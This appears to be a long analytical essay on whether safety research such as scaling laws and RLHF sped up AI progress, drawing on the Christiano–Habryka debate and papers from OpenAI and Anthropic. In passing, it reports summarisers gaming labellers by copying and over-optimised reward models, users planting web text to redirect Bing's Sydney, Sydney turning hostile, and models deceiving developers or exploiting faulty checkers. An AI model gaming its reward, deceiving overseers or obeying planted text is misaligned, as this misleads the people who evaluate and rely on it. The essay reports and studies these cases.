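The strongest claim comes from a filmed conversation between Anthropic's founders, released in late 2024. Amodei said that applying human feedback to language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since earlier models were not smart enough for it. Another founder added that the safety team had done the scaling work because forecasts of AI progress would help people take the team and safety seriously. One founder also recalled a fear from those years that AI would become powerful without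 understanding human values or even being able to communicate.

These reasons support different amounts of scaling:

- Understanding human values required a model of language, but not necessarily the largest one anybody could train.
- Human feedback required a model good enough for people's judgements to improve it. Christiano's plans for debate required more than that.
- Forecasting required only enough models to establish a trend, and most of those could be small.

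The forecasts also had to be public to persuade anyone outside OpenAI, and a graph that persuades a sceptical researcher that AI will soon be powerful can also persuade an investor. A forum commenter suggested that the forecasts might be the most dramatic case ever of a prediction affecting its own outcome.

Amodei's phrase "the whole reason" is probably an overstatement. More likely, hopes for human feedback gave people who already believed in scaling another reason to pursue it. By their own account, the founders had believed in larger models since the mid-2010s, and one recalled Amodei explaining "the big blob of compute" before they worked together. OpenAI also had its own reasons to approve the expense, such as staying at the front of the field, as its Charter required.

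### An outside account

The journalist Karen Hao supports the founders on the basic point. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) writes that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF "had begun as AI safety projects" and later brought OpenAI commercial success. An early Anthropic employee has called her an unreliable source on the company. But she criticizes Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so she had no obvious reason to credit Anthropic's founders with a better motive than they had. Her account came after several of theirs, though, and may rest partly on the same people's memories.

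She also writes that many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff came to regret the outcome, feeling that the company had turned their work against their values, and that they blamed Sam Altman. Their complaint holds only if OpenAI could have used the work differently. This is plausible for code generation or RLHF, since a company can decide what to do with a method. But any company can use a published scaling law, whatever the people who discovered it wanted.

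According to Hao, Amodei favored speeding up the development of AI while limiting its adoption, a position that would make scaling consistent with caution. Researchers should have powerful systems in the laboratory well before the public gets them. The plan is coherent, but it requires developers to hold back products that competitors are selling and to fund ever larger models without the revenue from those products.

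Scaling also brought resources into safety research. Hao reports that AI safety funding from effective altruist sources exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half as much a year over the previous seven years. She says the money both reflected and strengthened a growing belief that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had made the danger more urgent. If larger models speed up safety research, they can make up for some of the time lost to faster AI progress. However, much of the increase in funding had a source other than scaling. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed in November 2022, was one of the main donors.

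### Anthropic's case for the frontier

In its 2023 strategy, Anthropic gave the old motive as a reason for the company to exist. It argued that some safety research is possible only on "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, so somebody who puts safety first must be able to train them.

It argues that the most serious problems, such as a model deceiving its developers, may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also argues that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, or Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also have to learn how safety methods change as models grow, because a fix that works at one size may fail at the next. Finally, it argues that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can provide convincing evidence.

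According to Anthropic, renting another company's model would not be enough, because customers do not get the access needed for interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of a network, or for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also wanted to be able to put new safety methods into real systems quickly.

Anthropic's 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety" used the scaling laws to argue that AI safety research was urgent. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times more computing power, and expected the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow by a factor of about 1,000 over the next five years. It thought this and other evidence supported a chance of more than 10% that broadly human-level AI would be developed within a decade.

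The company acknowledged the worry about acceleration, writing that it had to make every effort to avoid "safety-motivated research" that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It called the choice "a difficult trade-off" and argued that research it considered vital would slow down dramatically if the most safety-conscious researchers stayed far behind the frontier.

Anthropic said it limited the harm in two ways. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also held back the first version of its model Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, and used the model for safety research instead. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

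By holding Claude back, Anthropic sacrificed the chance to release a strong chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei said in the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the preceding months. But the decision shows only that Anthropic was willing to let another company go first, because the reason for holding back largely disappeared once a competitor had released a similar model.

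### Objections to the case

In *Anthropic*, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the strategy unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have very strong reasons to speed up, he argued, and a company that expects to resist them should explain how. He also found no explanation of how Anthropic would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety research.

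His second complaint is the more serious one. Anthropic limited what it published and released, but a competitor can also speed up a race by raising money, hiring researchers and training a strong model in private. Hoffman had objected to OpenAI in 2017 for a similar reason.

Some of Anthropic's research also suggests that projects vary a lot in how much they need frontier models. The company planned to deliberately train harmful tendencies such as deception into small models, because these are safer to study, and it had already interpreted small language models with some success. Its argument for using frontier models is stronger for debate, which weak models cannot take part in at all.

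Anthropic also wrote that it should always act as if safety might turn out to be unsolvable, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI and Anthropic's role would be to raise the alarm. Evidence from frontier models would be especially valuable in this worst case, but the same models would attract more competitors, who would have to stop for the alarm to do any good.

Later events made critics more suspicious. Several people who had talked to Amodei, one of them in October 2022, came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at the frontier but release only the second best. Others pointed out that the company never seems to have explicitly committed to this. Critics say that it abandoned the policy without announcing it when it released Claude 3 Opus in 2024. They also cite a leaked presentation to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of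 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company that believes this has a strong reason to be among them, which was Matuschak's point about incentives.

### A stronger charge than RLHF

Christiano thought critics of RLHF were objecting to the wrong work. In the 2023 discussion where he defended RLHF, he wrote that "the big argument for negative impact" came from safety-motivated people helping to train language models. He found this a more interesting disagreement but did not elaborate there.

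Several facts support his ranking. A larger model can do things that a smaller one cannot, whereas RLHF mostly changes how a model uses the abilities it already has. The scaling laws also gave any company with enough money a reason to train larger models. The safety benefit came late, as Christiano conceded.

Oliver Habryka disagreed with him about RLHF but considered GPT-3 similarly important. He guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment in AI more than the step from GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, to ChatGPT. He still thought the second step had been very harmful, and that human feedback was responsible for at least half of its effect.

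## 2019–2023: How much human feedback improved language models

Habryka's view that human feedback accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect depends on how much the method had improved language models by then. In the four main experiments, published between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic applied the 2017 preference-learning method to language models.

"Improvement" can mean three things. A model may do a task better, such as translating a letter with fewer mistakes. It may do what the user asked, such as translating the letter when an earlier model would have continued writing it. Or it may become safe to sell to the public because the company doesn't expect it to insult people. Only the first makes the model more skilled, but all three can bring in money.

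### GPT-2 and the summariser that copied

Irving's team at OpenAI finished its first language project in September 2019, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the best of four outputs.

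A model that learns only to raise its predicted reward can drift into incoherent text. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a text, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives that text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gave it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries, *β* was 0.1. If training makes a summary 1,000 times more probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.7. The team had scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the summary has to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty.

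The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons, and 20,000 worked no better. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. GPT-2 could already write cheerful sentences, so the training mainly made it better at doing what was asked.

The team collected 60,000 human judgements of summaries. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, which made the researchers suspicious. They found that the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Using the first three sentences of each text as the summary did slightly better than the model.

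Human feedback had made the model better at satisfying labellers but had hardly taught it to summarise. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences usually remain true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets. The copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 of them, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

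### Better summaries in 2020

A year later the team tried again with larger models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also supervised the labellers better, giving them detailed instructions and regular corrections. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

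Labellers chose between each model's summary and the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, but those from a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. They gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size. The larger feedback model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had been trained only to summarise Reddit posts.

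Some of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence among the four that human feedback can make a model do a task better. It is weaker evidence that comparisons work better than demonstrations, because the supervised models had learned from whatever Reddit users wrote, while the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful judgement. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better human data rather than from the use of comparisons.

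The reward model could also still be gamed. When the team trained a model too hard against an earlier version of it, labellers liked the summaries less and less, until higher predicted scores meant worse summaries. But the method worked with moderate training, and Christiano later recalled that it had seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

### InstructGPT

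That work led to InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. In one example the team picked out, someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. The largest GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog.

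Training took three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them.
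3. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to score well on another set of 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point.

In the most famous result, contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instructions and good responses. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best opening, so a little work on the prompt provided some of the benefit of the training.

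The contractors judged whether an answer was what the customer wanted, and GPT-3's output was often not an attempt at one. The result therefore mostly measures whether the models did what was asked. The small model had not learned more about the world than the large one, but InstructGPT did improve in one respect closer to skill. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

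For the dispute about RLHF, the more useful comparison is between InstructGPT and a model of the same size that had been through only the first step, training on demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. This clear advantage does not show how much better its answers were, because a model whose answers are slightly better on nearly every prompt will also win most comparisons. InstructGPT was also trained using all the rankings, so this test again does not show what the same amount of human work would have achieved with demonstrations alone.

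Contractors also found InstructGPT more appropriate than GPT-3 as a customer assistant, which comes closest to measuring whether it was safe to sell. Because it followed instructions better, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but was much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text. The team had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

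All this cost little computing power compared with training GPT-3:

| Stage, for the model with 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models. This was encouraging for people who wanted companies to spend money on alignment, but it also meant that a company could make its product much more attractive with less than 2% of the computing power it had already used. Customers could even get answers that people preferred from a model a hundredth of the size, which is far cheaper to run. The worry about capability side effects was partly that alignment research would make such inexpensive improvements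 possible.

### When alignment costs performance

After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop in performance an "alignment tax" and wanted to remove it.

To remedy this, they mixed the reinforcement learning with more practice at predicting ordinary text. This reduced the drops in performance on every test without making contractors like the answers less. The model now beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, but still fell short on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well, because it sharply reduced the predicted reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

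Anthropic's researchers found that the alignment tax depended on the size of the model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that teaching a model to rank answers worked much better than teaching it to imitate good ones, and that the advantage often grew with size. The paper compared ways of training for alignment rather than finished products, but its result gave Anthropic a reason to pursue training on preferences.

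In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, so that the reward model could learn what to avoid. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not first fine-tune the models on written demonstrations.

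The researchers then gave the models general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF severely lowered the scores of the small models. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised average scores when the prompt contained only the question, but made little difference when the prompt also included worked examples. This suggests that the training added little knowledge and mainly taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was wanted.

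Programming gave a similar result. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models trained on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any code. The large models got better at writing short functions, while the small ones got worse. But the team described the gains as modest and found that prompting the original model with a few examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

A company that tested RLHF only on small models would have concluded that alignment hurts performance. Bai and colleagues warned against extrapolating from small models, although they noted that the 52-billion-parameter models had produced most of the training conversations, which may have given the large models an advantage. Their results also weaken the strongest form of the acceleration worry, because on these tests RLHF made large models more convenient but not much more capable than a well-written prompt could.

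Anthropic's work dealt more directly than OpenAI's with the kind of safety that makes a model easier to sell. People could provoke harmful responses far more easily from models trained only for helpfulness than from those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two aims conflicted, and reward models trained on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. The conflict hurt larger models less. When the team gave harmlessness ten times more weight, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest lost 1.5%. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". They meant this as an argument for safety, but Habryka could have quoted it as evidence that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI.

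### Why ChatGPT succeeded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. That month, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue because imitation worked nearly as well. Habryka replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

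That overstated the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI had also built GPT-3.5, a considerably better underlying model, in the two and a half years since GPT-3. Christiano thought other changes mattered more than RLHF. ChatGPT was a free, easily accessible conversational assistant for ordinary people, while earlier models had mostly served software developers. Many people had not noticed how good language models had become, so they discovered several years of progress at once. He guessed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues.

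Both men could point to two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning on a reward model, and it released the second a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested the second was a real but modest improvement. If the models differed in no other way, comparing them would be close to an experiment on how much RLHF contributed.

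Other things probably did differ:

- Human ratings had also shaped text-davinci-002. OpenAI fine-tuned it on demonstrations and on those of its models' own answers to which people had given the highest mark, 7 out of 7. Some researchers would count this as a simple form of RLHF. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 therefore leaves out part of what human feedback contributed.
- OpenAI warned that it might train different models on different data. It listed June 2021 as the end of the training data for both, but two collections of text with the same end date can still differ. It may also have improved text-davinci-003 in ways it did not describe. Either would make RLHF look more powerful than it was.
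- Neither model was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained specifically for conversation. Someone who had tested text-davinci-002 in dialogue found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out, but could not tell which change was responsible.
- Tests of average quality say little about how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something outrageous.

Habryka's case rested mainly on that last problem. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers, and he thought demonstrations of good dialogue would be much harder to produce than comparisons between responses and would give developers less control over controversial answers. A demonstration shows the model one acceptable response, while a comparison can also penalise a bad response the model has produced, including one nobody had anticipated. Christiano replied that demonstrations give finer control over what a model does, but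 that supervised training works less well. Another participant guessed, as a compromise, that the two methods differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how often they produce bad ones.

Anthropic's experiments support part of Habryka's argument, since training on comparisons of harmful responses did make the models harder to provoke. But Bai and colleagues did not test whether careful demonstrations could have done the same. The success of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, may count against his argument. One commenter thought it relied mostly on prompts and fine-tuning on role-play, though its underlying models may also have been trained with RLHF.

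The timing does not show how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from RLHF and how much came from its being a free product that people could easily try. OpenAI had published its InstructGPT results eight months before ChatGPT without attracting a mass audience, which suggests that a successful method was not enough without such a product. But text-davinci-002, which OpenAI was selling for much of that period, had not been trained with full RLHF. Developers got a model that had, text-davinci-003, at almost the same time as the public got ChatGPT.

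The two men were also comparing ChatGPT with different alternatives. Christiano imagined replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training on good dialogues, which would still have taught the model to be a helpful assistant. RLHF probably made only a modest difference to ordinary answers compared with that alternative, and its effect on the risk of scandal is unknown. If the alternative is instead a raw GPT-3.5 that merely continued the user's text, the whole effort to make models do what people asked was indispensable. How far safety research can be blamed for ChatGPT therefore depends on how much of that effort counts as safety research. Companies also fine-tuned models on examples for ordinary commercial reasons, so the wider effort is harder to credit to safety researchers than RLHF is.

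### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users soon discovered that its internal name was Sydney and that it could become hostile towards them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, using the next best methods available. Habryka saw this as the missing experiment. If Gwern was right, Habryka argued, a company with plenty of money had tried the alternatives to RLHF and ended up with a product he called "economically unviable".

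The argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. Outsiders inferred the training method mainly from how the chatbot behaved, so it is circular to attribute its bad behaviour to a lack of RLHF.

Even if Gwern was right, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had been through RLHF. On this view, better training examples would have produced a better chatbot. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that Sydney would still fail in much worse ways than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

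Sydney also read web pages while answering, which ChatGPT did not do at the time, and some users put text online in the hope that Sydney would find it and change its behaviour. Gwern mentioned this when he argued that scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how well a model holds up against hostile users. These attempts support Habryka's general point about the value of reliability, but they make Sydney a worse comparison with ChatGPT, which did not face them.

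Sydney is therefore good evidence that a capable model can embarrass its owner, but it is weak evidence that only RLHF could have prevented the embarrassment. The evidence for that second claim would be stronger if Microsoft disclosed how it trained the chatbot and what it changed afterwards.

### Preference training beside newer methods

In later work, RLHF still did not reliably improve models' general ability. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that reinforcement learning could make a model worse than its supervised starting point at following instructions on a broad collection of language tasks. The decline was smaller when the reward treated different kinds of request differently and checked whether the answer was relevant. In another experiment on Anthropic's data, training with a ready-made reward model raised the model's win rate in comparisons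 from 15.9% to 19.6%, but its answers also grew from an average of 126 tokens to 154, and its rate of repeated phrases doubled. As with the summaries of 2020, part of the apparent improvement in quality may reflect a preference for longer answers.

By 2025 developers were also making heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Bai and colleagues had used short programming problems only to test their models, running each program to see whether it worked. The same check can serve as the reward during training, so people do not need to compare answers. A model can then train on problems that its human judges could not solve, and it cannot succeed just by sounding convincing, although it may still exploit faults in the checking program.

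This changes which advances can be credited to or blamed on preference training. It remains useful for advice, essays and conversation, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Progress in mathematics and programming owes more to rewards based on checkable answers, so the case for blaming RLHF is weaker there. RLHF's connection to that progress is indirect, through the people and software that OpenAI's safety researchers had brought to reinforcement learning on language models since 2018.

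## 2022–2023: Estimates of how far the work shortened timelines

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published his defence of RLHF, and Oliver Habryka disputed it in the comments. Both accepted that RLHF made AI more useful and that this brought AGI somewhat closer. To find out how much they disagreed, they guessed at the numbers, starting with how much money ChatGPT had drawn into AI and ending with how many weeks sooner AGI would arrive.

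### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that this added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable. He argued that many other things had also affected investment, such as decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI and the unexpected success of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. If each got credit on the same scale, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He also thought that even without ChatGPT, people would have noticed the same progress by the time OpenAI released GPT-4.

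Habryka then explained his reasoning:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion. New companies and organisations would account for about $100 billion, and firms such as Google and Microsoft for the rest.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that depends on which products succeed. Products therefore account for $50–125 billion.
3. $10 billion is 20% of the lower figure and 8% of the higher one. He thought that was about right for by far the biggest AI product of the last few years.

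Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He also pointed out that his own objection was flawed, because independent causes' shares of the variance add up to 100%, but the sizes of their effects do not. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

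He guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

Neither of them wrote down a formula for turning money into weeks. A simple one that roughly fits Christiano's answers is

weeks gained = 52 × *p* × *y* × *e*

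Here *p* is the extra investment as a share of the total, *y* is the number of years it lasts, and *e* is the percentage by which AI progress speeds up when investment rises by 1%. If *e* were 1, a 5% increase lasting one year would gain 2.6 weeks. Christiano's answer of less than a week implies that extra money brings sharply diminishing returns. With *e* = 0.35, a 2–5% increase gains 0.4–0.9 weeks if it lasts one year and 0.7–1.8 weeks if it lasts two. The table starts from the two-year case and changes one assumption at a time.

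| Assumption changed | Weeks gained |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7–1.8 |
| The extra money flows for only 15 weeks, until GPT-4 would have attracted it anyway | 0.1–0.3 |
| The extra money lasts five years | 1.8–4.6 |
| Progress rises in proportion to money (*e* = 1) | 2.1–5.2 |
| Total investment is only $150 billion | 2.4 |
| Each extra dollar counts three to five times as much as an average one | 2.2–9.1 |

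The $150 billion total comes from another commenter's objection. He calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, and spent $300,000 on salary and $600,000 on equipment per person, each would need to hire about 55,000 people. Their entire staffs numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed that the major companies would instead invest about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations gives $150 billion. The lower total makes ChatGPT look more important, because the same $10 billion is a larger share of it.

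### Why Habryka's estimate was higher

Habryka thought much of the money that followed ChatGPT would go directly towards AGI. He had earlier estimated, in what he called a random guess, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He therefore multiplied the extra $10 billion by three to five.

Whether that is too much depends on how the rest of the money was spent. Suppose a tenth of all AI investment was going to AGI research. On Habryka's ten-to-one scale, the average dollar then counts as 1.9 application dollars, so money spent entirely on AGI research counts 5.3 times as much as the average, and money split evenly between research and applications counts 2.9 times as much. But if 30% of all investment was going to AGI research, the average dollar counts as 3.7 application dollars, and money spent entirely on AGI research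 counts only 2.7 times as much as the average. Habryka's range therefore holds only if AGI research was a fairly small part of the total.

Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he allowed for an unlikely case in which ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race between companies. For example, a 6% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years adds about six weeks to the average speedup. Much of the gap between their estimates therefore came from a possibility that neither could estimate well. Christiano thought they often differed this way because he gave more weight to underlying trends and Habryka to chance events.

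Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after UBS published an estimate of its number of users. He did not give a new figure in weeks. If his earlier range in weeks also rises by half, it becomes 12–24 weeks.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, or at least 4–8 weeks on his original range. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have done almost as well. If RLHF contributed a tenth of the effect, it would account for less than three days of his estimated one to four weeks. They therefore disagreed much more about RLHF than about ChatGPT, and that disagreement depended on how the two training methods compared, which neither of them could settle.

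### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano later added a footnote about his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

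These guesses are consistent with one another, though they all come from one person and could all be wrong. A day and a half is about 0.1% of four years, and a little over four days is 0.3%. His guess about his rank also fits if 10,000 people contributed to AI progress and each person's contribution was inversely proportional to their rank. The tenth person would then account for 1% of progress, the thirtieth for 0.34% and the hundredth for 0.1%.

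If Christiano's true contribution was 1%, it shortened the four years by about 15 days. The total would also be about 15 days if his contribution was 0.3% but the same speed-up continued for another ten years because others kept building on the work. The upper end of Habryka's estimate for RLHF is two months, and Christiano's contribution over the four years would have to be about 4% to match it. That would be a remarkable share for one person, although RLHF was a team's work and Habryka was not estimating Christiano's part in it.

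In the footnote, Christiano also softened the original post's claim that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that his effect was in some sense a big acceleration, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant. He was responding to readers, including Habryka and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had understood the post in very different ways. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) admired the post's honesty but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten superintelligence.

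### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano expected a small effect for several reasons. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, and when more people work on AI at the same time, each one adds less than the one before. He also expected RLHF to become commercially important only gradually, and argued that by the time it mattered to companies, other people would almost certainly have developed it. He gave the example of John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano thought he would probably have done RLHF or something equally good anyway.

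Habryka was not convinced. Schulman cared about safety too, and Habryka thought Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. He said Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system, and he excluded it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind would be a poor test too, since its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Geoffrey Irving had since moved there from OpenAI.

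In February 2023, Conjecture, a London alignment company, replied to Christiano at greater length in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to do so. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text adventure game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. That is good evidence that a useful idea can go unnoticed for years, though a single case does not show how often this happens.

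Conjecture also argued that a small advance early on can have large consequences, because AI progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out. The effect is less alarming when the advance is measured in time. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a safety project raises it by 1% today. In ten years, capability will be 1,034 times today's level instead of 1,024 times. The gap in capability will have grown a thousandfold, but the faster world will still be only five days ahead, as it was at the start. When the line of research runs out and progress levels off, the five-day lead may disappear.

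The lead does grow if the project also speeds up later progress. If dangerous AI is ten years away, making progress 1% faster brings it 36 days closer. Conjecture's argument is therefore strongest for research that attracts new money or competitors, as Habryka thought RLHF had done through ChatGPT, and much weaker for a technique that simply arrives early.

Conjecture also warned that small effects add up if every alignment researcher dismisses their own. If 200 researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by a third of a day, together they shorten timelines by more than two months. The benefits of their work add up too, so the balance of harm and benefit is no worse, but the warning is still a reason to count small harms carefully.

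### Does replaceable work have any benefit?

If others would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's work on it did little harm, but it may also have done little good. Christiano answered that developing a method sooner matters because it gives safety researchers more time to work on whatever comes next.

Christiano's defence is strongest if safety researchers needed the method before companies did. Suppose that his team started using RLHF on language models in 2019 and that others would otherwise have started in 2021. Safety researchers then gained two years with the method while companies could do little with it commercially. The method would have been available by the time ChatGPT appeared either way, so the early start would have added little to the race. Christiano made roughly this argument when he wrote that his team had done the work "before it was a big deal commercially".

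If other people would not have started until 2024, safety researchers gained five years, but the early start also contributed to the success of ChatGPT, which was released during those years. Assuming a later start by others therefore increases both the estimated benefit and the estimated harm, and the same date has to be used for both.

Christiano's case is weakest on what safety researchers did with the extra time. He admitted that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly on models as small as GPT-3. If so, having the method for two years before 2021 produced experience and software but few of the results he had wanted from it. One forum commenter raised, without endorsing it, the view that safety researchers should leave RLHF to the companies, which would need it for their products, and study the problems it does not solve. Christiano thought those problems were hard to work on productively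 before anyone had built the simple version.

### Overhang

Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, so most of the time gained would be lost again when people caught up. He estimated that a company that held back ChatGPT might have gained up to four weeks. If catching up cancelled three-quarters of that, at most one week would remain, and the change would be more sudden than it would otherwise have been.

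Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Once chain-of-thought prompting became public, AI companies trained their models to reason that way, and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture believed that progress had been drastically slower because few people knew the technique for years. Christiano's argument holds in this case only if the companies later made up for those lost years. They may have adopted the technique quickly, but research that built on it still started later.

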